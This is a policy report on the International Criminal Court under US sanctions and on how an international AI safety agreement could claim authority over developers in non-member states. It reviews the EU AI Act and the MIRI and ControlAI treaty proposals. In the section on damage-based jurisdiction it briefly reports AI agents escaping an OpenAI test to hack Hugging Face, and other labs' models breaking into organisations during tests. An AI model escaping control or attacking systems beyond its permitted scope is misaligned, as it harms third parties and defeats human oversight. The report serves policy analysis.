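The United States and Russia took a joint position on the Court on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration. In one of its four points, they supported state consent and officials' immunities and agreed that the Court "and other similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction", according to the text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They did not name the other bodies, but the phrase could cover the planned tribunal for Russian aggression against Ukraine.

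The declaration contains no joint sanctions or other measures against the Court. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to IBTimes UK. The three leaders also had different interests regarding the Court. Putin is wanted by it and Trump's officials fear that Trump might be one day, while Xi faces neither a warrant nor an open investigation. China's support for the declaration is consistent with its objection in Rome to jurisdiction without consent.

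The larger change was in the American position. In 2023 the United States ordered its agencies to share evidence of Russian crimes with the Court, and Trump's 2025 order did not protect Russians. In Shenzhen, Trump endorsed a principle that would protect Putin as well as Netanyahu. The next day he said that Putin "especially is not happy with" the Court, according to Human Rights Watch.

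## Are the member states holding together?

Most members have stayed in the Court and keep funding it. The seven that gave notice of withdrawal in 2026 make up about 6 per cent of the membership, and none of them is a major funder. The members are less united when supporting the Court conflicts with their other interests. Hungary and Tajikistan let wanted leaders visit and go home, and the European Union has not used its main legal defence against American sanctions. When the annual meeting opened on 30 November 2026, the members disagreed over whether to offer Washington concessions.

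### What the members have said

In February 2025, just after Trump signed his second sanctions order, 79 states, a little under two thirds of the members, declared their unwavering support for the Court. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing Reuters, reported that Italy and Hungary did not join the declaration. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called for a review of membership in organisations under American sanctions.

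Eight governments issued a joint statement after the court-wide sanctions of October 2026. Magyar Hírlap's *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok* (2026) lists them as Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Denmark and the Netherlands. The 79 states that signed the first statement came from around the world, while these eight are the G7 countries other than the United States, plus two others, so the smaller number does not mean that support fell. Italy, which had not signed the first statement, joined the second.

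The members have been more cautious when they speak as a group. At their December 2025 meeting, they adopted a declaration of concern about "threats and sanctions" that did not name the United States, an omission that Justice in Conflict's *Things are not fine* (2025) criticizes. Britain's delegation told the same meeting that members needed to talk to non-members and understand their views.

### Who is leaving, and why

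| State | Announcement or notice | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | October 2016 | October 2017 | Western bias against Africa |
| Philippines | March 2018 | March 2019 | The Court's inquiry into the drug war |
| Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger | Announced September 2025, notice in 2026 | 2027 | "Neocolonial repression" |
| Venezuela | July 2026 | 2027 | Geographical bias |
| Chad | By early August 2026 | 2027 | Cited the United States |
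| Nauru | 2026 | 2027 | Unclear |
| Tajikistan | 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2027 | "Politicization" of the Court |

Only Chad's withdrawal has a clear link to American pressure, because its government named the United States, according to the Associated Press report *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting*, published in La Nación. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise says that not all seven withdrawals can be linked to Washington.

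The three Sahel states, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, announced their decision to withdraw ten months before Rubio began his campaign to dismantle the Court. Their military governments had already broken with France and moved closer to Russia. UA.News' *ICC president to seek support after US sanctions* is therefore misleading when it describes all seven withdrawals as a response to Trump's July 2026 call for members to leave.

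Entrevue's *ICC loses another member* separates the Sahel states from Chad, Nauru, Venezuela and Tajikistan, which all moved to leave after Washington's campaign began. But the timing alone does not prove that Washington caused these departures. Venezuela complained of bias, according to Euronews' *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróságból* (2026), and it had its own reason to leave, because the Court was investigating its security forces.

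Russia probably had more to do with Tajikistan's decision. The notice of withdrawal is dated the day of Putin's visit, although parliament had approved the withdrawal a month earlier. Leila Nazgul Seiitbek, a human rights advocate quoted in The Insider's *Tajikistan moves to withdraw from International Criminal Court after Putin's visit* (2026), thinks President Emomali Rahmon put his patron before the treaty. She adds that he may also fear cases against his officials over the 2022 border conflict with Kyrgyzstan and the suppression of protests in the Gorno-Badakhshan region. But two other former Soviet republics have joined the Court, Armenia in 2024 and Ukraine in 2025.

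Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, a state that leaves still owes any unpaid contributions and must keep cooperating in cases that began before it left. In October 2017 the judges authorised an investigation in Burundi two days before its withdrawal took effect, so the Court kept jurisdiction over earlier crimes there. As the article is worded, Tajikistan would have to arrest Putin even after its withdrawal takes effect in November 2027, because the case against him began in 2023. But the Court would need a Security Council referral, which Russia could veto, to investigate crimes committed in Tajikistan after that date.

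The year's delay before a withdrawal takes effect gives a country time to change its mind. South Africa and the Gambia gave notice in 2016 and revoked it in early 2017, South Africa after a ruling by its own High Court and the Gambia after a change of government. In Hungary, Orbán's government gave notice in June 2025, and he then lost office. His successor, Péter Magyar, cancelled the withdrawal shortly before it was to take effect on 2 June 2026, as The Brussels Times' *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC* reports. Parliament approved the cancellation by 133 to 37, with five abstentions, according to Gamereactor's *Hungary decides to stay as a member of the International Criminal Court*.

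### Failures to arrest

Netanyahu visited Hungary in April 2025, five months after the Court issued a warrant for his arrest. Orbán's government refused to arrest him and announced during the visit that Hungary would leave the Court. Hungary still had a duty to arrest him because it was still a full member. The Court's judges found that Hungary had broken its duty to cooperate, and the Assembly discussed the finding that December, according to Particle News' *ICC asserts independence at Hague assembly as members confront US sanctions* (2025).

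Putin has visited Tajikistan twice since the Court issued its warrant for him. Before the first visit, in October 2025, the Assembly's president, Päivi Kaukoranta, wrote to remind the Tajik government of its duty to arrest him. HotNews.ro's *Curtea Penală Internațională intervine în timpul vizitei lui Vladimir Putin* reports that President Rahmon welcomed him in person the next day. The judges ruled against Tajikistan in March 2026, but it did not arrest Putin when he returned that November.

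The Assembly can do little about such cases. Its president can write letters, and the members can debate a refusal or condemn it in a resolution. But the Rome Statute does not let them fine or expel a state for letting a suspect go, or take away its vote, which a member can lose for falling two years behind with its contributions. The 2026 programme included a session on non-cooperation on 5 December, according to Libnanews (2026).

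The judges had already ruled against Mongolia for receiving Putin in 2024, but that ruling did not deter Hungary or Tajikistan from hosting wanted leaders. All three governments valued their relations with the visitor or his country more than their standing at the Court. The warrants still restrict travel, because a wanted leader has to choose hosts he trusts.

### Keeping the Court running

The Court and its members have done more to prepare for sanctions than to punish non-cooperation. The Court has adopted open-source software and paid salaries in advance, and Middle East Eye reported in December 2025 that it had also taken other protective measures, which it kept confidential.

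Some members are paying early. Japan, the largest contributor, promised to pay its 2027 share before the end of 2026. The Court's president, Tomoko Akane, said this would cover nearly two months of spending, which at the 2026 budget would be about 30 million euros. Early payment helps because the American licence allows members' contributions only until 7 April 2027. But the Court still needs a bank that will hold the money and pay it out after that date.

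One option is for the European Central Bank to handle the Court's funds. Infokava (2026), citing JusticeInfo, says diplomats want a solution by mid-February. Pieter Omtzigt, a former Dutch member of parliament now at the European Stability Initiative, a think tank, has urged national central banks to open accounts for the Court. A commercial bank could lose its access to dollars if the United States sanctioned it. The United States would find it much harder to sanction the European Central Bank, because doing so would damage the US financial system.

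A central bank account would not solve every problem. A judge under individual sanctions needs an ordinary bank to receive his salary, and the Trust Fund for Victims needs partners in countries that do not use the euro. Insurers and software suppliers could also refuse to work with the Court even if it could pay them safely.

### The blocking statute

The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996 to counter American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The regulation forbids European people and companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. It applies directly in every EU country, but *Defending Justice* (2025) concedes that governments have applied it rarely and in different ways. That legal brief is by Al-Haq, a Palestinian group that the United States later sanctioned.

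At present, a Dutch bank may lawfully close the Court's account out of fear of American sanctions. If the EU added the American sanctions order to the annex of its blocking statute, closing the account for that reason would break EU law. The Dutch authorities could penalise the bank, and the Court could ask a judge to declare the closure void. A bank that expected serious damage from keeping the account could ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions.

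In June 2025, after the United States sanctioned a Slovenian judge among others, Slovenia asked the EU to activate its blocking statute. Spain did the same in May 2026. The Netherlands has asked Brussels to prepare the measure, although its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it a "nuclear option", according to Voice of Vienna's *Europe Moves to Protect ICC From US Measures*. On 19 October a Commission spokesperson said the statute was "on the table" but no decision had been made, according to News' *EU weighs activating blocking statute to protect ICC from US sanctions* (2026). Three weeks later the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called it a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026).

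The EU says it is waiting because it hopes for a diplomatic solution. The statute could also expose European banks to penalties in the United States for obeying EU law, or in the EU for obeying American law. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO have close ties to the American financial system. Their operations in the United States would remain subject to American law.

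The EU's blocking statute has a poor record over Iran. Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. The EU added them to the statute's annex that August, but European companies left Iran anyway, including the French oil company Total, which gave up a large gas project. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade without dollars, but it completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

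A 2021 ruling by the EU's highest court showed how hard the ban is to enforce. Telekom Deutschland had ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The judges said a company may end a contract without giving a reason. If the evidence suggests that it did so to comply with listed sanctions, the company must prove otherwise. But national courts must consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses.

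TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps* concludes that the EU cannot make its companies put European law before access to the American market. That is probably true of large banks, but the Court needs only a bank, an insurer and some suppliers, whereas Iran wanted trade and investment from a whole continent. The Court could look for companies with little business in the United States, and the statute might give them a reason to keep serving it. The statute would not bind companies in the Court's 98 members outside the EU.

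The Court's supporters want the EU to act before the American licence runs out. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) makes that argument, and the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) says that sanctions already discourage European organisations from working with the Court. The Commission cannot wait until April to decide. Its Iran update, adopted on 6 June 2018, took effect two months later, after the European Parliament and member governments had had time to object. On the same timetable, the Commission would need to act by early February 2027.

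### The Assembly of November 2026

The Assembly was due to meet at the UN in New York, but on 28 September its Bureau moved the session to The Hague because American sanctions and visa restrictions might have kept out the Court's elected officials, some delegations and NGO representatives. The Independent reported that even at the previous meeting in The Hague, two American human rights groups had pulled out of events for fear of breaking the sanctions.

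The members had already faced American demands at that meeting. Asem reports in *ICC shuns US demands to drop Israel war crimes probe* that a diplomat from an EU country had relayed them the month before. The United States wanted the Court to drop its Palestine and Afghanistan investigations, and it wanted the members to bar prosecutions of citizens of non-member states. The members did not agree to either.

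A year later some members were readier to negotiate. Before the 2026 session, diplomats circulated talking points that included limiting the Court's jurisdiction and ending its power to prosecute serving heads of state. *ICC members seek to avert crippling US sanctions* (2026), a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, describes another idea, exempting soldiers on international missions. The table shows how each idea would affect people the Court wants or might want. Nobody has drafted the proposals yet, so the table relies on a plain reading of them.

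| Idea | Putin and Netanyahu | Gallant, a former minister | Russian commanders in Ukraine | American soldiers on an international mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt serving heads of state and government of non-members | Exempt while in office | No change | No change | No change |
| Exempt soldiers on international missions | No change | No change | No change | Exempt |
| Limit jurisdiction to members' nationals | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

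Only the last idea would give Washington most of what it wants, and three diplomats told Reuters that the members were unlikely to accept it. The diplomats knew of no concrete proposal to amend the Rome Statute. They expected the members to decide at the session who might lead talks with the United States, but not what to offer. The members had reached no agreement when the session opened, and it was due to end on 7 December.

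### Why an amendment would take years

Under Article 121 of the Rome Statute, if the members cannot reach consensus on an amendment, two thirds of all members must vote to adopt it. Most amendments then take effect for everyone only a year after seven eighths of the members have ratified them. Changes to the definitions of the crimes bind only the states that accept them. Limiting the Court's jurisdiction or Article 27, which denies immunity to leaders, would require ratification by seven eighths of the members.

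| | With 125 members | With 118, if all seven leave |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to adopt | 84 | 79 |
| Ratifications needed | 110 | 104 |
| Members that can block it by not ratifying | 16 | 15 |

The 27 EU members could therefore block an amendment on their own, and so could the 33 African members. An amendment can also fail simply because parliaments are slow to ratify it. In 2015 the members agreed to delete Article 124, the seven-year opt-out for war crimes that France had used. Few of them still cared about that article, but its deletion has not taken effect. A limit on the Court's jurisdiction would be much more controversial.

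This explains why diplomats talk about clarifying the Court's powers instead of amending the treaty. The Assembly can change the Court's procedural rules by a two-thirds vote, with immediate effect. In November 2013 it let judges excuse defendants with the highest public duties from attending their trials, a change meant for Kenya's leaders. But if a rule conflicts with the Statute, the Statute prevails. The members could also declare how they understand the articles on immunity, though the judges would decide how much weight to give the declaration.

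Members could protect some troops without changing the treaty. Article 98 limits the surrender of suspects to the court where a status-of-forces agreement applies, and in 2002 the EU accepted narrow agreements for people on official missions. The Security Council could also suspend a case for twelve months at a time. Talks with non-members might include requests to defer warrants, according to Opinio Juris' *Efforts to Protect the ICC from Sanctions* (2026).

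### Should the members compromise?

The argument for compromise is that the Court may be unable to function after April if it loses its banks and suppliers. Its power over serving leaders of non-members has produced no arrests, and the legal basis for that power is disputed. The founders of the special tribunal for Ukraine have already accepted that it cannot try Putin while he is president. If a similar rule for the ICC persuaded Washington to extend the licence, victims of crimes in Darfur, Libya or the Philippines might gain more than victims elsewhere lost.

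Human rights groups reply that such a bargain would let the Trump administration decide whom the Court may prosecute. Amnesty International (2025) warned that Washington would want the Palestine investigation halted and might want assurances about non-members' citizens, and said that members should oppose the sanctions instead of trying to appease Washington. Changing the rules for heads of state would also weaken the case against Putin. The states that referred Ukraine to the Court regard the warrant for his arrest as one of its main achievements.

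Even a member that doubts the Court's view of immunity has reason to be wary of this bargain. An exemption for serving leaders would not protect a former American president, and it would leave the Palestine investigation open. It would therefore not meet Washington's demands. The members could promise an amendment by April but not deliver one, and Washington could change its licence at any time. Concessions in Rome and Kampala did not persuade the United States to accept the Court's jurisdiction over Americans.

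The members could still negotiate for more time without narrowing the treaty, because the State Department has said it can adjust the licence. Talks would be less risky if the Court already had a bank that could pay its staff after 7 April.

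## On what basis could an AI agreement claim authority over developers in non-member states?

The members of an AI agreement would have the clearest authority over a foreign developer that sells products on their territory, and they could exercise that authority under their own national laws. They would also have a good claim if the developer's systems caused damage there, or if it used staff or computers there. None of these grounds would let them stop a company that trains a dangerous model at home and has not yet sold it or harmed anyone with it. Some of the people most worried about AI want to forbid such training everywhere, but the Rome Statute offers no precedent for that.

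### The states that might form a coalition

Two joint declarations from the autumn of 2026 suggest who might join such an agreement. On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a call for control of "frontier" (the most capable) models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed 22 names that day, from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Fifteen of the 20 countries belong to the ICC. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by late October, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026).

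The leaders want companies to test their models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain capability levels. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency, defines no thresholds and requires no tests.

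Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a second declaration on 9 November, after a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list of signatories does not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company.

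The companies promised to publish the known risks of their systems, let independent experts evaluate them and build in ways to shut them down. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The French government's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

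Neither declaration claims authority over developers in other countries. The Paris text refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which leaves the power with each government. Most unusually, American companies accepted commitments in that text even though their own government had not signed it.

The United States and China have stayed out of both declarations. At the UN Security Council in September, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express by a defence and technology adviser. The US Treasury secretary did attend the Paris meeting. China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and has proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation. The two countries have also agreed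 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

### A developer in N

Suppose a company in N, a country outside the agreement, trains a model there and then sells access over the internet to firms in P, a member country. An AI agent running on the model later breaks into a hospital's computers in P, and several patients are injured. N's government sees no reason to act.

P could base its authority on the sale, the damage, any staff or servers the company has in P, or the nationality of its managers. The table shows how much authority each basis would give P.

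| Basis for P's authority | Training in N | Sale in P | Damage in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale in P | Only as a condition of selling there | Yes | Yes, if the company sold the model there |
| Damage in P | No | No | Yes, even without a sale |
| Staff or servers in P | Only the part of the work done in P | Only the part done in P | Only the part done in P |
| Managers who are P's citizens | Those managers personally | Those managers personally | Those managers personally |

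**Sale.** P can refuse to let the company sell the model until it has passed a safety test. It can also ask how the company trained the model, because a state may base conditions for entering its market on what happened elsewhere. In 2011, for example, the EU's highest court ruled that the EU could charge a foreign airline landing in Europe for the emissions of its whole flight, including the part outside European airspace.

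Like the ICC's territorial jurisdiction, a market-access condition depends on something that happens in P. But P's own regulator can apply it, so P does not need to delegate any power to an international body. Madeline Morris's main objection to the ICC, that P cannot delegate its right to try N's soldier, therefore does not apply here. The agreement would only commit its members to adopt the same conditions. If they wanted an international agency to do the testing, each member could still make the final decision under its own law.

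The company can avoid P's rules by not selling there, whereas a soldier cannot undo a crime he has committed in P. This choice makes the condition easier to justify but also limits what it can achieve. The condition is least effective against developers who give their models away. The Indian Express article notes that Chinese models that anyone can download already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. P can regulate local firms that use such a model, but the model's developer may have no sales in P to lose.

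**Damage** is the closest match to the ICC's territorial rule. The hospital's computers are in P, so P's prosecutors can treat the break-in as a crime committed there, even though the company never left N. The ICC's judges reasoned in much the same way about the Rohingya whom Myanmar's army drove into Bangladesh.

The harder problem is finding someone to convict. The crimes the ICC tries generally require intent and knowledge, and the company's managers probably neither planned the break-in nor knew about it. P would have a better chance with a charge of negligence, if its law has one that fits, or a claim for compensation. If the company has no property in P, collecting the money may depend on N's courts.

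P's claim would also be weaker if the harm were indirect, for example if the model helped N's companies put P's companies out of business. Competition law goes furthest in allowing claims based on indirect harm. In a 2017 case about the chip maker Intel, the EU's highest court accepted that the EU can act against conduct abroad if its effects in Europe are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Governments disagree about how far to extend this principle to other fields.

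A claim based on damage does not depend on a sale. In July 2026 AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. If an organisation harmed in this way were in P, P could act against the developer before the model went on sale anywhere. But P could act only after the damage had happened, so this basis would be of little use if the agreement exists to prevent a catastrophe.

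If a company based in a non-member state rents a data centre in a member state for part of its training, or runs a research office there, the member state can inspect the site, limit the work done there or forbid it. This is the most secure basis in law, because the member state would be regulating activity on its own soil. The company could respond by moving the work to a non-member state, so the member state's influence would depend on how much the company needed that state's engineers or electricity.

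The ICC can try a member state's citizens wherever they commit the crime. A member of an AI agreement could likewise forbid its own citizens, including managers at foreign developers, to take part in certain AI training abroad. Of the four bases for authority, only this one covers work done entirely in a non-member state. But the ban would apply to the manager and not to the company, which could replace him with a citizen of the non-member state. The member state would also have to wait for him to come home, or ask another state to extradite him.

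### Training that has harmed nobody yet

Now suppose the company employs only N's citizens and does all its work in N. It has not sold the model in P, and the model has not damaged anything there. The company may be using the model privately, for instance to design a more powerful one. P may have good reason to be afraid, but none of the four bases gives it authority over the company.

International law has two other grounds for jurisdiction that do not require such a link. A state may punish some acts by foreigners abroad that threaten its security, such as counterfeiting its currency. Governments accept this for a short list of offences, and training an AI model is not one of them. A state may also punish a few crimes, including piracy and genocide, regardless of who committed them or where. Germany's unsuccessful proposal for the ICC was based on this idea.

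Forbidding training in N would go even further than Germany's proposal. The crimes in the Rome Statute were already largely crimes under customary law, so N's soldier had no right to commit them before P joined the Court. No comparable rule forbids a company from training a large model. If P and its partners declared such training illegal in N, they would be creating a new obligation for a state that had not agreed to it, which Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out.

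The UN Security Council could impose obligations on non-member states. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to take measures to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI would bind states whether or not they had joined any treaty, but the United States or China could veto it.

Without a resolution, members could still make the training harder by withholding what it requires. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris declaration. A Dutch export ban would apply to ASML rather than the company in N, so the Netherlands would need no authority over N or its developers. The ban would work slowly, though, because the company could keep using the chips it already had.

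### The EU AI Act

The EU already applies a market-access condition to foreign developers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. (General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task.) Companies outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. The Act also covers some AI systems that run abroad if people use their output in the EU.

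The strictest rules for these models depend on how much computation went into training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Most of these duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 50 billion euros could be fined up to 1.5 billion.

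The Act affects training abroad only slightly. A developer covered by the Act must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. But the Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. In the example, the Commission could question the company in N about a model it sells in Europe, but could not stop the company from training one for its own use.

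The injured patients would have to seek compensation under other laws. A new EU directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product, and allows people to claim compensation without proving that the developer was negligent. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

It is too early to know how well the Act works on large foreign developers, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Some campaigners already think the EU is too timid. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the Finnish-Norwegian call because a worldwide treaty would take years to negotiate, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behaviour, and that governments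 could start by consistently enforcing existing laws. The AI Act allows fines that large for the biggest companies but does not provide for prison sentences.

Under the Act, France, Germany and the other EU members have also delegated the power to fine companies from outside the EU to the Commission, a body above their own governments. American governments have often complained that the Commission treats American technology companies unfairly, but they have put little emphasis on the argument that France had no right to give it this power. The EU is a much closer union than the ICC's membership, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that N would object more to the rules than to who enforces them.

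### Making market access conditional

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr want a larger group of countries to use their markets in this way. In an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, which PYMNTS summarises, they name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. These countries would admit an AI company to their combined markets only if it met common requirements, including tests before release and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr hope the countries can agree on an agenda before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

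Their proposal has the strongest legal basis of the three main plans for dealing with foreign developers, because each member would regulate its own market. Trade agreements limit how members could regulate, since they generally forbid governments from treating one country's companies worse than another's without a good reason. A safety test that applies equally to French, American and Chinese models should be easier to defend than a ban on models from countries outside the agreement.

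The politics would be harder. India did not sign the September call, and Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not among its first signatories. Libnanews reports that after the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. A developer facing a different test in each country might leave the smaller markets.

LaForge and Orr also want "red lines" for the development of frontier AI. Members could enforce these on their own territory, and could exclude the products of a company that crossed one elsewhere. They could not bind a company outside their territory that did not want to sell to them. LaForge and Orr cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as precedents, and do not make the comparison with the ICC.

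### The middle-power agreement

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed a much more forceful treaty to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). They believe superintelligence could cause human extinction or give whoever controlled it permanent power over every other country. Middle powers cannot win a race to build it, and none can stop the race alone. The organisations argue that without a coalition, these countries would have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respected their sovereignty afterwards.

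The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. Like the Rome Statute, it could therefore start without the United States or China. The Rome Statute needed only 60 states of any size, whereas this threshold is meant to ensure that members have some economic power from the start.

On a rough count, the first signatories of the September call and the whole of the EU together produce about a quarter of the world's GDP but have less than a tenth of its population. They would meet the first condition, but would meet the second only if India or several other populous countries joined. Most of those leaders have agreed only to explore a new institution, which is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to this treaty.

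Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would also agree in advance which kinds of AI research were too dangerous and what the penalty for each would be. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose them together, so the target could not easily single one out for retaliation.

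The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for the trade restrictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good precedent because it bars its members from trading certain chemicals with states outside it. Such a rule binds only members, so a non-member loses the trade but acquires no legal duty. The rule might still breach other trade agreements, although most of those contain exceptions for national security.

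The harsher penalties resemble the American sanctions on the ICC's judges, which punish conduct abroad that the United States cannot forbid. A coalition could likewise use its own banks and markets against N's developers. Its members would then find it hard to argue that such sanctions are wrong in principle when the United States uses them against the Court.

The treaty's last resort is force. Members would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, against which a state may defend itself. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments, including the American one, think a state may strike first if an attack is about to happen, but many others reject this or would accept it only in extreme cases. Training a model is not an attack in the ordinary sense, and nobody can reliably say when a model is about to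 become dangerous.

The agreement's members could not settle this question among themselves. A state outside the agreement has a right under the UN Charter not to be attacked, and the Charter takes priority over any other treaty that UN members sign. Bombing a data centre in that state would also look very much like aggression as the ICC's members defined it in Kampala.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the proposal honest about what would be necessary, because it has middle powers threatening to sabotage a former ally's digital infrastructure. But he sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. His objection is about power more than law, and the proposal partly accepts it. It concedes that economic isolation might not stop a superpower that believed superintelligence was close, so it calls for the coalition to form early.

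### A treaty led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume, by contrast, that no agreement can work unless both the United States and China join. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. They admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

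Their draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk, and some existing models exceed it. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and would have to keep any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

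The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. This is closer to the 1994 draft of the ICC, with its Security Council control, than to the court the Rome conference created. It would also reverse the non-member problem, because the developers outside the treaty would be in smaller countries and the two superpowers would be enforcing it against them.

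Under the treaty MIRI has described, the coalition would refuse non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them, and would ban imports of their AI services. Members' citizens and companies could not fund, teach, equip or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue such work would risk arrest. If a project was credibly moving towards superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions, then disrupt it with cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware. MIRI's *Summary* adds that states could carry out "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" if nothing else worked.

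The early steps have a sound legal basis because they rely on members' control over their own trade and citizens. The rule against assisting banned research uses the same kind of authority that P has over its citizens who manage a company in N. It would be more effective here than in a treaty of middle powers, because so many leading researchers are American or Chinese. But the draft goes beyond this control when it authorises members to destroy a non-member's computers. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, and non-members never agreed to be judged by that presumption.

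MIRI's draft borrows from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and MIRI's *The Coalition* compares the plan to military alliances between rivals facing a common enemy. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and it allows inspections. The draft suggests that Taiwan could consent to the AI agreement in the same way, without becoming a party. Ukraine similarly accepted the ICC's jurisdiction by declaration.

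A coalition led by the United States and China could act through the UN Security Council, a legal option that the middle powers lack. If Russia, Britain and France did not use their vetoes and enough other members agreed, the Council could order every state to respect the limits on training and authorise force against a state that refused. A state outside the AI treaty would then have a duty to comply under the UN Charter, which it had already accepted.

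## What retaliation should an AI coalition expect, and could it withstand it?

A coalition that set conditions for foreign AI developers should expect tariff threats, visa bans and pressure to join an American bloc instead. The US government has already used or prepared all three in disputes over technology. A coalition that included the European Union could probably withstand them, since the EU has kept fining American companies despite the threats. The coalition would be in much more trouble if the US government cut off its access to American models, chips and cloud services (computing rented over the internet). A cutoff would also hurt American companies, so it is less likely than a tariff.

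### American reactions to European rules

Besides the AI Act, the EU regulates American technology companies through the Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to act against illegal and dangerous content, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the biggest companies can favour their own services. Both laws cover services offered in Europe, so their legal basis is much like that of a market-access condition for AI.

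American officials object to them anyway. David Sacks, a White House official, compared the Digital Services Act to a tariff on American companies, according to The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained of "extraterritorial censorship". Germany's foreign minister replied that the Act has no effect outside the EU, as Dawn's *Uproar in EU over US sanctions against anti-hate campaigners* reports.

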